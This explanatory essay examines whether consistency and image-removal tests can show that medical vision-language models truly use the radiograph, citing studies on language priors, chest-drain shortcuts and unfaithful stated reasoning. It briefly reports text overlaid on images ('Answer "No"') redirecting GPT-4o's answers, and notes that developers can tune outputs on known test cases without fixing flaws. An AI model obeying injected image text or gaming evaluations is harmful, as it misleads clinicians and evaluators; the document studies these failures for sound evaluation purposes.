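# Can Consistency Tests Certify That a Vision-Language Model Relies on What It Sees?

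## What grounding means and what a certificate would claim

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. Developers have adapted VLMs to answer questions about medical scans and to help drive cars, where a mistake can injure someone. Evaluators often see only a model's inputs and outputs, which makes it hard to judge because a model can give sensible, consistent answers about an image while making little or no use of it.

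A hospital's AI assistant might receive a chest radiograph and the question "Is there a pleural effusion?", which asks whether there is fluid in the space around the lung. The image is x, the question is q and the model's answer is f(x, q), following the notation for medical VLMs in *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026).

### From an image and a question to an answer

Most current VLMs share one design, which *LRCP* (2026) sets out. A vision encoder, which is a neural network for images, converts the radiograph into a list of numerical vectors. A second component, the projector, maps those vectors into the space where a language model represents tokens, the words and pieces of words that it works with. The language model then receives these "visual tokens" together with the tokens of the question and writes its answer one token at a time:

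p(answer | v, t) = p(y₁ | v, t) × p(y₂ | v, t, y₁) × p(y₃ | v, t, y₁, y₂) × …

Here v is the visual tokens, t is the question and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer. For a yes-or-no question, the first factor almost entirely determines the answer. The formula does not require the probabilities to depend on v. A network that gave "yes" the same probability for every radiograph would still fit it.

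Training is supposed to make the model's output depend on v. Developers train the model on pairs of images and captions to reduce its cross-entropy loss on the caption, as *LatentLens* (2026) describes. That loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. According to *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), developers usually train in two stages. They first train only the projector, keeping the language model frozen, and then tune the system on instructions about images.

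The penalty depends only on the probability, not on how the model arrived at it. Suppose, as an invented example, that "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the training questions about effusions. A model that gives "yes" and "no" equal odds has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that has learned the base rate, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for every image, has an average penalty of 0.33, which is a reduction of more than half without any use of the radiograph. Medical training data do contain such regularities. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) points to question phrasings that are almost always followed by "yes" in chest X-ray datasets.

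The language model also has biases from its earlier training on text. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten VLMs an image together with a written description that contradicted it. On everyday photographs, when the image and text led to different answers, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text in 86% of the cases where it followed either one, and Claude Sonnet did so in 10%. Deng and colleagues suggest that an imbalance between text-only and multimodal training data causes this preference. All ten models are now old, and the percentages will not carry over to their successors. The spread between models probably matters more, since it means that the preference for text has to be measured separately for each system.

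### How language priors came to light

A language prior is a model's tendency to answer from the wording of the question and learned base rates. Researchers noticed it almost as soon as they had models to test. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examined answers to 263 questions that each appeared with at least 25 images. For 56% of the questions, the simplest of the paper's three models gave the same answer for at least half of the images. The winner of that year's visual question answering challenge did so for 40%.

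Repeating an answer across images is not a fault when the right answer is the same for all of them. People had written "What covers the ground?" only for pictures with snow on the ground, for example. The trouble with the dataset was that a model could score well by repeating answers. The challenge winner scored 73% on questions where it gave one answer for just over half of the images, against 60% overall. Agrawal and colleagues remarked that such behaviour is in a sense "correct", since the training objective is meant to capture the statistics of the data.

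*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016, revised 2017) measured those statistics. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" without looking at the image scored 87% on questions that began "Do you see a", because the question writers could see the image and people rarely ask about something, such as a clock tower, that isn't there.

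To fix this, they built VQA v2, a dataset of paired images. For each image, question and answer, they showed a crowd worker 24 similar images and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. A model that uses only the question must give the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong.

Models trained on the old data did worse on the new pairs. The challenge winner fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and a model that received no image at all fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. Goyal and colleagues concluded that existing models had learned severe language biases. The results also support a milder reading, that the images had been contributing something all along and the lost points had mostly come from the wording of the questions, because the winner's lead over the imageless model barely changed (12.2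 points before, 12.8 after). The pairing was imperfect, since workers found no suitable partner for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of the pairs the new answer was the same as the old one.

### Image dependence, evidence dependence and faithful reasoning

A model has to use the image to some extent to get both images of a pair right. But getting both right doesn't show which part of the image the model used, and that matters a great deal in a hospital.

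The weakest claim an evaluator might make about the effusion assistant is **image dependence**, which means that its answer to a fixed question q changes for at least some changes of image. Formally, there are radiographs x and x′ for which f(x, q) and f(x′, q) differ. An assistant that always answers "yes" does not meet even this condition. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026) reports an audit of eight systems, one of which, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question regardless of the radiograph.

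**Evidence dependence** is stricter. The answers must vary with the part of the image that bears on the question, and in the right direction. In an upright patient, fluid collects at the base of the lung and blunts the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs. 200 mL of fluid is usually enough to do this, but *Comparative Interpretation of CT and Standard Radiography of the Pleura* reports that 500 mL or more is sometimes present without any blunting. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* describes how, in a patient lying flat, the fluid spreads into a veil-like haze that is harder to recognise. If x shows fluid and x⁻ is the same radiograph with only the signs of fluid removed, an evidence-dependent assistant answers "yes" to x and "no" to x⁻.

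Suppose the assistant has learned to answer "yes" when a radiograph shows a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let out fluid or air. Patients with drains have often had effusions, so this shortcut works well on past cases. The answers vary from one radiograph to the next, so image dependence holds. But the assistant misses effusions in untreated patients, who have no drain, and keeps answering "yes" after a drain has removed the fluid.

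There is good evidence for this shortcut in a related task, detecting pneumothorax (air around the lung). *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that an image classifier's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The classifier received no question, so a language prior cannot explain the gap. It must also have used something besides drains, since 0.770 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The evidence for effusions is more circumstantial. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), the words in clinical notes that best predicted the label "pleural effusion" included "thoracentesis" (drainage by needle), "tube" and "pleurx", a make of drain.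 These words come from notes rather than images, but they make it plausible that an image model would rely on drains.

Lotfinia and colleagues separated the two properties more crudely, by replacing each radiograph with another patient's. The replacement sometimes had the same label for the finding in question and sometimes the opposite one. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label was opposite and 13.6% when it was the same, so its answers varied with the image but hardly with the finding. Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% and 22.3%, respectively, which is much closer to how a model that relies on the finding should behave. Even that result does not establish evidence dependence, because another patient's radiograph can differ in many other ways, including the presence of drains.

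**Faithful reasoning** requires that the reasons the model states are the ones that produced its answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes a report by the US standards agency NIST, which describes an accurate explanation as one that "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". The assistant might respond properly to a blunted angle, so that evidence dependence holds, but then write that it saw a curved fluid level and a shift of the heart. Those are standard signs of effusion, and a language model can learn from radiology reports that such phrases go with a "yes". A radiologist who checked the stated signs would not be checking what produced the answer.

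One way to look for this is to alter the explanation. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) uses an editing model to change exactly one clinical detail in a VLM's written reasoning, such as the side of the chest or the severity, so that a reader who relied only on the edited text would reach a different answer. If the VLM's own answer doesn't change, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning.

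Of the three claims, evidence dependence implies image dependence, but faithful reasoning implies neither. An assistant that writes "there is a drain, so there is probably fluid", and answers for that reason, is reasoning faithfully from a bad reason. Grounded visual reasoning therefore means having all three properties. Medical papers often use "grounding" more narrowly to mean linking a phrase to a region of the image, as *MedGround* (2026) does. A model could draw a perfect box around the fluid when asked to and still answer the yes-or-no question from the question's wording.

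A model can answer accurately without relying on the image. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, a language model that received no image scored 91.8% on a set of questions where every finding was present, and a constant "yes" would have scored 100%. Grounding doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since an assistant that depends on the right evidence will still miss an effusion that leaves the costophrenic angle sharp.

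### Why evaluators turned to consistency

If accuracy can mislead, an evaluator wants another sign of reliability, and consistency under rewording is an attractive one. Two doctors looking at the same radiograph might ask an assistant "Is there a pleural effusion?" and "Can pleural effusion be identified?" If it answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, at least one answer is wrong, and the evaluator can count the failure without knowing which. The test requires no new labels from radiologists and no access to the model's internals.

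*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces consistency testing to three earlier pieces of work. In 2019, Shah and colleagues studied models that changed their answers when a question about an image was rephrased. The CheckList method of 2020 tested language models under controlled changes, and in 2021 Elazar and colleagues found that language models contradicted themselves on logically equivalent questions. *PSF-Med* (2026) applied the idea to radiology on a large scale, with 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and three to five paraphrases of each. It argues that clinical evaluation should measure consistency separately from accuracy, because existing tests did not show whether a model would keep the same answer when a question was rephrased.

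That seems right, but consistency is a poor stand-in for reliability in general, a use that Sadanandan and Behzadan say is increasingly common for medical VLMs. Repeatable answers can be far from the truth. In *Quantitative estimation of pleural effusion volume on chest radiography*, Schiller, Pristoupil and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 estimate the volume of fluid on radiographs of 88 patients, four times within one response. The estimates agreed with one another almost perfectly (a coefficient of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement), but they missed the volume measured by CT by 264 mL on average, when the median effusion was 389 mL. Two experienced radiologists did about as badly, so much of the error seems to come from the radiograph itself, but the agreement between the model's estimates did not reveal it.

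### What it means to certify

A certificate that evaluators could reasonably issue would be a claim limited to a named system, task and population of inputs, backed by tests that the system would probably have failed if the claim were false. For the assistant, it might read: "Version 3.1, asked whether an upright frontal chest radiograph of an adult from these four hospitals shows a pleural effusion, changes its answer correctly in at least 95% of cases when the signs of fluid are removed." This claim would not cover children, patients lying flat, version 3.2 or pneumonia.

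The standard for these tests comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She considers a claim severely tested when it has passed a test "that probably would have found flaws, were they present". Severity therefore depends on how likely a pass would be if the claim were false. An assistant that always answers "yes" has a 100% chance of passing a rewording test, so a pass cannot support a claim about image use. Mayo also distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones. An evaluator may have good reason to expect that a new model from a careful developer uses its images, but that expectation does not replace a test the model could have failed.

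Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, applies the same logic to algorithms that may be predicting the wrong thing, such as a depression screening tool that actually detects anxiety. She describes such tests as built to detect violations of a property, not to certify definitively that it holds. No set of tests could certify a VLM in that definitive sense, because a proof of evidence dependence would have to cover every radiograph the assistant could ever receive, while tests cover a sample and leave a margin of error.

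A certificate also differs from a regulator's approval, which is a decision about whether a company may sell a product. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes several routes to market for medical devices. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. In the 510(k) route, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. An assistant could in principle match an older product in every respect that the reviewers compare while both rely on drains.

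How much a certificate can claim depends on what the evaluator may inspect. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect the weights and internal activations and retrain the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides evidence of how the actual system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough, because the results depend heavily on which inputs the evaluator tries, and because a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

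Both points hold, but they apply to the three claims to different degrees. Image dependence and evidence dependence are claims about how outputs change with inputs, so a black-box evaluator can test them directly with well-chosen images. Faithful reasoning is a claim about how the model gets from input to output, and a black-box evaluator has only indirect evidence of that.

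## Testing for consistent answers, and what a pass proves

A consistency test changes something that should not matter and checks whether the answer stays the same. In the most common version, the evaluator keeps the radiograph fixed and rewords the question. The evaluator writes several rewordings of each question, discards any that change its meaning, gives the rest to the model and counts how often its answer changes. Much of the result depends on how the evaluator chooses which rewordings to discard and how they count the changes.

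### Writing rewordings and checking their meaning

GPT-4 wrote five or six rewordings of each of the 26,850 chest X-ray questions in *PSF-Med*. It swapped in synonyms, rearranged sentences, made questions broader or more specific, and reframed them around presence and absence. GPT-5-mini then compared each rewording with its original and kept it only if both would have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible chest X-ray, which left 92,856 rewordings. Claude Haiku 4.5, from a different developer, gave the same verdict as GPT-5-mini on 91.6% of a sample of 500 pairs.

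The "every possible X-ray" standard is right because questions on the same topic can require opposite answers. For example, a model that answers "yes" to "Is there an effusion?" and "no" to "Can an effusion be ruled out?" is consistent.

It is less certain that a language model applies the standard well. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used more checks for their tests of text-only models. They discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, used one model to judge equivalence, and used another to verify that each question implied the other. Human reviewers then examined about 1,250 pairs and judged 92–98% of them equivalent, depending on the dataset.

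*PSF-Med* has no such human review, and some of its examples would have benefited from it. One rewording replaces "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung", and another replaces "atelectasis" with "lung collapse". Atelectasis is lung tissue that has lost its air, and "collapsed lung" could reasonably mean either that or a pneumothorax. If a model changes its answer in response to one of these rewordings, the problem may be the rewording.

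Looser checks make the results harder to interpret. In *Knowing or Guessing?*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues built a set of 144,000 medical questions. Models varied the original questions at the level of words, sentences and meaning, and wrote new answers to go with them. GPT-4o checked that each new question needed no medical knowledge beyond the original, but this doesn't guarantee that the answer stayed the same. One version of LLaVA-Med fell from 75.4% to 61.9% on yes-or-no radiology questions, and some of that drop may have come from questions that had become different or harder.

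Evaluators usually set the model to pick its most probable next word every time, so that chance doesn't change the answer. They should still send some identical inputs twice to measure the noise floor, which is how often the answer changes when the input doesn't. A parser then reduces each response to "yes" or "no". *PSF-Med* discarded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses, depending on the model, because they were hedged, off-topic or unclear. Discarding them can hide a small number of changes that a doctor would notice, such as a move from "yes" to "possibly".

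### Counting flips

There are two common flip rates. The per-paraphrase flip rate is the share of rewordings that get a different answer from the original question. The question-level flip rate is the share of questions with at least one such rewording. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* gives the example of a question with four rewordings, one of which flips the answer. The per-paraphrase rate is then 25%, and the question-level rate is 100%.

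If each rewording flips the answer with probability r, independently of the others, a question with k rewordings flips with probability

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r = 13% and k = 5, this comes to 50%. An evaluator could therefore accurately report either that the model kept its answer 87% of the time or that half of the questions got contradictory answers.

On the Boston images in *PSF-Med*, the model MedGemma-4B gave conflicting answers on 4.8% of individual pairs. If flips were independent, the question-level rates would be 14%, 18% and 22% for questions with three, four and five rewordings. The measured rates were lower, at 12.4%, 15.1% and 18.2%, so flips cluster slightly on certain questions. The rate still rises by about half between three and five rewordings, so question-level rates are comparable only when they use the same number of rewordings.

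*PSF-Med* covers nine models by its own count, though its main results list ten, including two fine-tuned versions of MedGemma-4B. The per-paraphrase flip rates, in percent, were:

| Model | MIMIC-CXR (US) | PadChest (Spain) | VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | 3.3 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| MedGemma-4B, layers 15–19 fine-tuned | 4.2 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
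| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9 | not given | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| CheXOne | 13.3 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| RadFM | 36.8 | 27.0 | not given |
| GPT-5-mini (500 hardest questions) | 19.3 | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (500 hardest questions) | 22.8 | not given | not given |

The last two rows are not comparable with the rest because the 500 questions were the ones on which the most models had flipped their answers. Even among the other rows, the order depends on the dataset.

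Whether the larger MedGemma model appears more consistent also depends on which part of *PSF-Med* one reads. In the main results for the Boston images, MedGemma-4B is steadier than the larger MedGemma-27B (6.7% against 10.6%). In a separate analysis of questions from the same hospital about whether a finding is present, the order is reversed (18.2% against 9.4%). A change of counting rule can't explain this alone, because a question-level rate should hardly ever be lower than the per-paraphrase rate for the same questions, yet the figure for MedGemma-27B went down. The separate analysis used 2,499 presence questions, whereas the filtered benchmark has only 956 from that hospital, so the analysis probably included material that the judge later removed.

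The type of rewording matters more than the choice between most of these models. Synonym swaps flipped 7.7% of answers, changes of sentence structure 8.3%, changes of scope 10.4%, and rewordings in the negation category 39.4%. *PSF-Med* describes the negation rewordings as harmless reframings, such as turning "Is there X?" into "Can X be identified?". But it also reports that its judge rejected 93.3% of them, while listing 16,714 as having survived. If those were the remaining 6.7%, GPT-4 would have had to write about 250,000 negation rewordings, which is more than it wrote of all types together. Some of the surviving rewordings may therefore have changed the question's meaning, in which case models were right to change their answers. The rate of about 8% for synonyms and sentence structure seems a safer estimate of how often a harmless rewording flips an answer.

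Sample cases in *PSF-Med* suggest that the formality of a question's wording caused some of the genuine flips. MedGemma-4B tended to answer "yes" to casual questions, such as "Can you see cardiomegaly?" (an enlarged heart), and "no" to formal ones that asked for "evidence" of the same finding.

This instability may not show up in accuracy, because changes from right to wrong can be offset by changes from wrong to right. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, tested four systems on multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tumours. Rewording the questions changed 8–23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. Faghih and colleagues found the same with text-only models. When they took GPT-3.5's majority answer across rewordings of a set of factual questions, its accuracy changed by about two points, but its answers to 40% of the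 questions did not all receive the same grade.

### Repeated samples and cosmetic image changes

An evaluator can also test consistency by sending the same image and question several times with random sampling switched on. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, drew ten answers per question and recorded the share that matched the most common one. This test is easy to set up, but a model that answers consistently under resampling can still change its answer when the question is reworded. According to *PSF-Med*, the developers of CheXOne reported high "self-consistency" based on repeated samples, but in that paper's tests the model changed its answer on 10–15% of rewordings.

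The third version keeps the question the same and changes the image in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made 27 variants of each image by shifting it up to 16 pixels, padding, cropping, shrinking or rotating it, or writing text over it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 7% of the variants changed the answer, and 36% of the images had at least one variant that did. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found nearly the same rates, 7.9% and 37.6%, for the newer and smaller Qwen3-VL-2B. The changed answers are concentrated in a subset of images, much more strongly than with rewordings. If the changes were independent, a 7% rate over 27 variants would affect 86% of images rather than 36%.

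Newer and larger models also have this problem. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that slight shifts in exposure flipped the answer on 9.6% of science questions for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, though both models got over 90% of the questions right. How alarming these flip rates are depends on how many shifts each image received. Jung and colleagues built their benchmark by searching for variants that flip a model's answer, and each search took 12.8 model calls on average.

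They also looked at where the answers diverge. Given two nearly identical images, the model writes the same text until one word differs (in their example, "a" against "another"), and the two answers end in different conclusions. Many flips start from a close choice between words. At 93% of the diverging words, the model's top two candidates were within 30 percentage points of each other in probability, compared with 12% of other words.

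Cosmetic changes to an image need the same scrutiny as paraphrases. Rotating a picture can change the right answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?", and blurring a radiograph could hide a slightly blunted costophrenic angle. GPT-4o changed its answer on 92% of images when Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote phrases such as 'Answer "No"' across them. That is a security problem, but hardly a failure to use the image, since the model had to read the text in the image to follow it. Wani and colleagues separated the effect of the instructions from that of the overlay itself, and found that overlaid instructions flipped 19.2% of answers, random letters 6.4% and empty boxes 4.3%.

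*Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to robots that follow spoken-style commands. It defines three consistency tests: one replaces "pick" with "grab", one changes the lighting a little, and one adds an object far from the target. Each test checks that the robot arm's path stays within a set distance of the original, so a robot that never moved would pass all three.

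### Why always answering "yes" passes

An effusion assistant that always answers "yes" is the radiology counterpart of the motionless robot. For any rewording q′, f(x, q) = f(x, q′), so its flip rate is zero on either count, and testing more rewordings, samples or image shifts cannot change that. Because this assistant passes perfectly without any image dependence, a perfect pass on a consistency test cannot prove image dependence, let alone evidence dependence.

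An evaluator who glanced through the outputs would catch that assistant. A harder one to catch would answer according to how common the named finding is, with "yes" for effusion and "no" for pneumothorax. Its answers would vary from question to question, and it would do better than chance on typical data. It would also pass every rewording test, provided that it recognised the synonyms. Comparing two versions of a question can't reveal a mistake that affects both equally.

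LLaVA-Rad is another real system of the first kind, like LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answered "yes" in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues. *PSF-Med* gives no flip rate for LLaVA-Rad on the Spanish images because the model had a "degenerate" bias towards "yes". Leaving the rate out was sensible, but the evaluators could decide to do so only because they had looked at something other than flips.

SlideChat, a model for microscope slides, is closer to the second kind. It was the most consistent of the four systems that Zhang and colleagues tested with reworded questions, and it scored 74.8% with the slide and 74.4% without it. The language model it was built on scored 43.5% without the slide, barely better than always choosing the most common letter (40.7%), so SlideChat had evidently learned during training how such questions tend to be answered. It still changed a quarter of its answers when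 only the sentence introducing the question varied.

### What a pass does to the odds

A pass could still be some evidence that a model uses the image, even if it isn't proof. Whether it is depends on how often models that don't use the image would also pass, which is the question behind Mayo's idea of severe testing.

In her account, a test is severe only relative to a particular claim, so the same result can be a severe test of one claim and worthless for another. Suppose the assistant answers 100 independent rewordings without a flip. If its true flip rate were 5% per paraphrase, the chance of that would be 0.6%, so the claim that its flip rate is below 5% has passed a severe test. The result does not severely test whether the assistant depends on the image, because a model that always gives the same answer would be certain to pass.

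The effect on an evaluator's beliefs can be worked out with Bayes' theorem. Say that the evaluator starts with even odds that a model is grounded, that 60% of grounded models pass a given consistency test, and that 90% of ungrounded models do. These figures are invented for illustration. After a pass, the probability that the model is grounded is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40

The pass has lowered it from 50% to 40%. A failure would have raised it to 80%, since only 10% of ungrounded models fail.

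This result depends on the two pass rates. If they were swapped, a pass would raise the probability to 60%, and if they were equal, a pass would not change it. Nobody seems to have measured these rates, which would require a large collection of models already known to be grounded or ungrounded. Ungrounded models could plausibly pass more often. A model that uses the image has to interpret ambiguous shadows, and may respond differently when one question calls a shadow a "mass" and another a "nodule", whereas a model that ignores the image is affected only by the wording. However, the data are limited. Of three models that *PSF-Med* compared, the most consistent was also the one that most often kept its answers when the image was blanked out, but the least consistent was not the one that relied on the image most.

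Making the test stricter doesn't help, and may make matters worse. A grounded model that flips on 2% of rewordings would have a 13% chance of getting through 100 of them without a flip, while the constant answerer would always pass. A hospital that demanded zero flips would mostly be rejecting grounded models like this one.

### Using the image without being consistent

Neither consistency nor image use implies the other. A pneumonia test in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can use the image and still answer inconsistently. Each model was asked about the same 100 chest X-rays, half of which showed pneumonia, using six wordings of the question. A model that gives the same answer to a wording regardless of the image must score exactly 50 on it.

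MedGemma-4B scored 56 when the options were "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia" and 75 when they came in the opposite order. Chance would almost never produce a score of 75, so the model's answers must have depended on the images. But reversing two options changed its score by 19 points, so they were far from consistent. (The score doesn't reveal which part of the images mattered.)

LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50 on all six wordings. McLaughlin and colleagues also report its F1 score for detecting pneumonia. This was 0 for both multiple-choice wordings, which is what a model would get by always answering "no pneumonia". It was 67 for the direct question of whether the image contained pneumonia, which is what a model would get by always answering "yes". The model's answers apparently depended on the wording and not on the image, which makes it both inconsistent and ungrounded. So failing a rewording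 test doesn't prove that a model uses the image either, whatever the Bayesian example might suggest about the average model.

Failing a cosmetic image test can prove that a model depends on the image. When Rosenfeld and colleagues moved a picture two pixels to the left, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer about whether there were two monarch butterflies in it from "yes" to "no". The model was running without random sampling, so the failure proves that its answer depended on the image, though in an undesirable way, since the shift was irrelevant to the question.

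### What consistency is good for

Consistency is still worth testing. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, so a model that contradicts itself on a share d of equivalent pairs has an error rate of at least d/2, averaged over the two wordings. If the paraphrases are valid, RadFM's flip rate of 36.8% on the Boston images implies an error rate of at least 18%, which is enough for a developer to conclude that the model isn't ready.

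Agreement also helps predict which answers are right. Mann and colleagues tested three small open models on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. The share of ten samples that agreed separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.78–0.81. The probability the model assigned to its own answer did little better than guessing (0.53–0.55). When all ten samples agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time.

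Rosenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern with NaturalBench, which, like VQA v2, pairs each question with two images that require different answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all items correctly, and 85% of those where rewording never changed its answer. On the 43% of items where no rewording, translation or image change altered its answer, it was right 91% of the time. Because of the pairing, a model that ignored the images could score at most 50%, so the stable answers must have drawn on them. On questions where one answer is much more common, the same stability could have come from a language prior.

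These findings are compatible with the argument about constant answers because they compare answers within a single model. Agreement separates the questions that are easy for that model from those that are hard, and the model answers the easy ones correctly more often. That doesn't make agreement a good way to compare models or to find out how a model reaches its answers. For a model that always says "yes", agreement is perfect on every question, so it can't separate them. A hospital might reasonably send the assistant's unstable answers to a radiologist, but only after establishing by other means that the assistant uses the radiograph.

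### Training for agreement

If a low flip rate were a good sign of grounding, training a model to have one should make it better grounded. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* describes what happened when its researchers tried this with MedGemma-4B. They showed the model pairs of equivalent questions about a radiograph and penalised the difference between its two sets of probabilities for "yes" and "no", which they called p and p′:

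loss = ½ [D(p ‖ p′) + D(p′ ‖ p)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The formula does not include the correct answer. Within the first pass through the training data, the model began answering "Yes" to every question, whatever the radiograph showed. Its accuracy fell to chance, although its answers were almost perfectly consistent.

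The researchers then added a second penalty, for giving a low probability to the correct answer. This time the flip rate on 158 test questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy stayed about the same (84.2% before and 82.3% after). Exactly half of those questions had "yes" as the right answer, so the model can't have reached that accuracy by always giving the same answer. On Spanish images it had not trained on, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose slightly.

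The second penalty prevents the crudest collapse, but it rewards a correct answer based on a language prior as much as one based on the image. *PSF-Med* reports a warning sign in the version of MedGemma-4B with all layers fine-tuned. This version had the lowest flip rate of any model on the Boston images, at 3.3%, but its accuracy on the Spanish images was 40.0%, compared with 59.0% for the original model. *PSF-Med* suggests that the fine-tuned model had memorised patterns in the text.

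A developer can also lower the flip rate without changing the model. *PSF-Med* tried rewriting each question into a fixed template, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", before MedGemma-4B received it. This cut the flip rate from 15.6% to 12.4%, while the share of answers that changed when the model was given another patient's image stayed practically the same (30.8% and 30.2%). The rewriter left 12% of questions unchanged because they matched no finding on its list. A perfect rewriter would reduce the flip rate to the noise floor, because the model would receive the same words every time.

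## Removing or swapping the image

To test whether the effusion assistant uses the radiograph, an evaluator can remove it and ask the question again. If the answer changes for reasons other than chance, it depended on the image. If the answer stays the same, the assistant may have ignored the radiograph, or read it and reached the same answer it would have guessed without it. Removal tests are easy to run, and the main difficulty is telling these two explanations apart.

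### What to put in the image's place

Evaluators use at least six replacements, and each leaves the model with something different.

| Replacement | What the model still receives | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Only the question | The answer depended on having an image |
| Blank image | A plain grey, white or black rectangle | It depended on the image having some content |
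| Random noise | Varied pixels without any objects | The same, with less risk that the model simply recognises an empty picture |
| Shuffled patches | The original brightness and texture, without the anatomy | It depended on how the parts fit together |
| Another patient's image | An ordinary radiograph | It depended on something that differs between patients |
| A closely matched image with a different answer | A radiograph that looks nearly the same | It depended on a fine difference, possibly the finding itself |

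*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* tried several of these on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and on three versions of it with further training. Two versions had gone through reinforcement learning, one with text-only medical questions and one with questions about images. The paper's own version is called CORAL. Each model answered the same 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

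| Model | Real image | Blank | Shuffled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| Further training on text | 56.3 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| Further training on images | 58.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 54.8 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 50.8 |

Blanking the image costs the original model 13 points and the image-trained version 12.5, so by that test they rely on images equally. Leaving the image out costs them 22 points and 4 points, so by that test the original relies on images far more. (The paper describes the image-trained version as performing best without an image, but its own figures show that it did slightly better with one.)

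The two tests can disagree because they give the model different inputs. A prompt without an image is ordinary text, and the language model can answer it from general knowledge or reply that it can't see a picture, which scores zero. A blank image still produces visual tokens, but they represent a grey rectangle, and the model has probably never had to answer an anatomy question from one. The paper doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers, so it is unclear which lowered the original model's score to 34.5%.

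Refusals can badly distort a removal test. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) put 4,751 questions to five models with and without their images. GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions without an image, and to 38% even with one. Counting an empty response as a changed answer would have made the model appear to rely heavily on the images. Reporting "same answer", "different answer" and "no answer" separately is safer.

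Swapping in a closely matched image may not change the correct answer. To train CORAL, the paper paired each image with the most similar one that had a different label. But that label answers the question the dataset asked about the second image, which may not be the question asked about the first. A radiograph labelled "no" because it shows no fracture may still show an effusion. Some pairs had a similarity of 1.00, so the replacement may have been the same picture with another question attached. If the paper's test pairs share this flaw, it could partly explain why swapping in the nearest match lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks but by 48–61 points on general ones.

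### Subtracting the noise floor

A changed answer is evidence of image use only if the answer would have stayed the same had the image not been changed. Many models choose their words partly at random, and some commercial interfaces for reasoning models don't let users turn this off.

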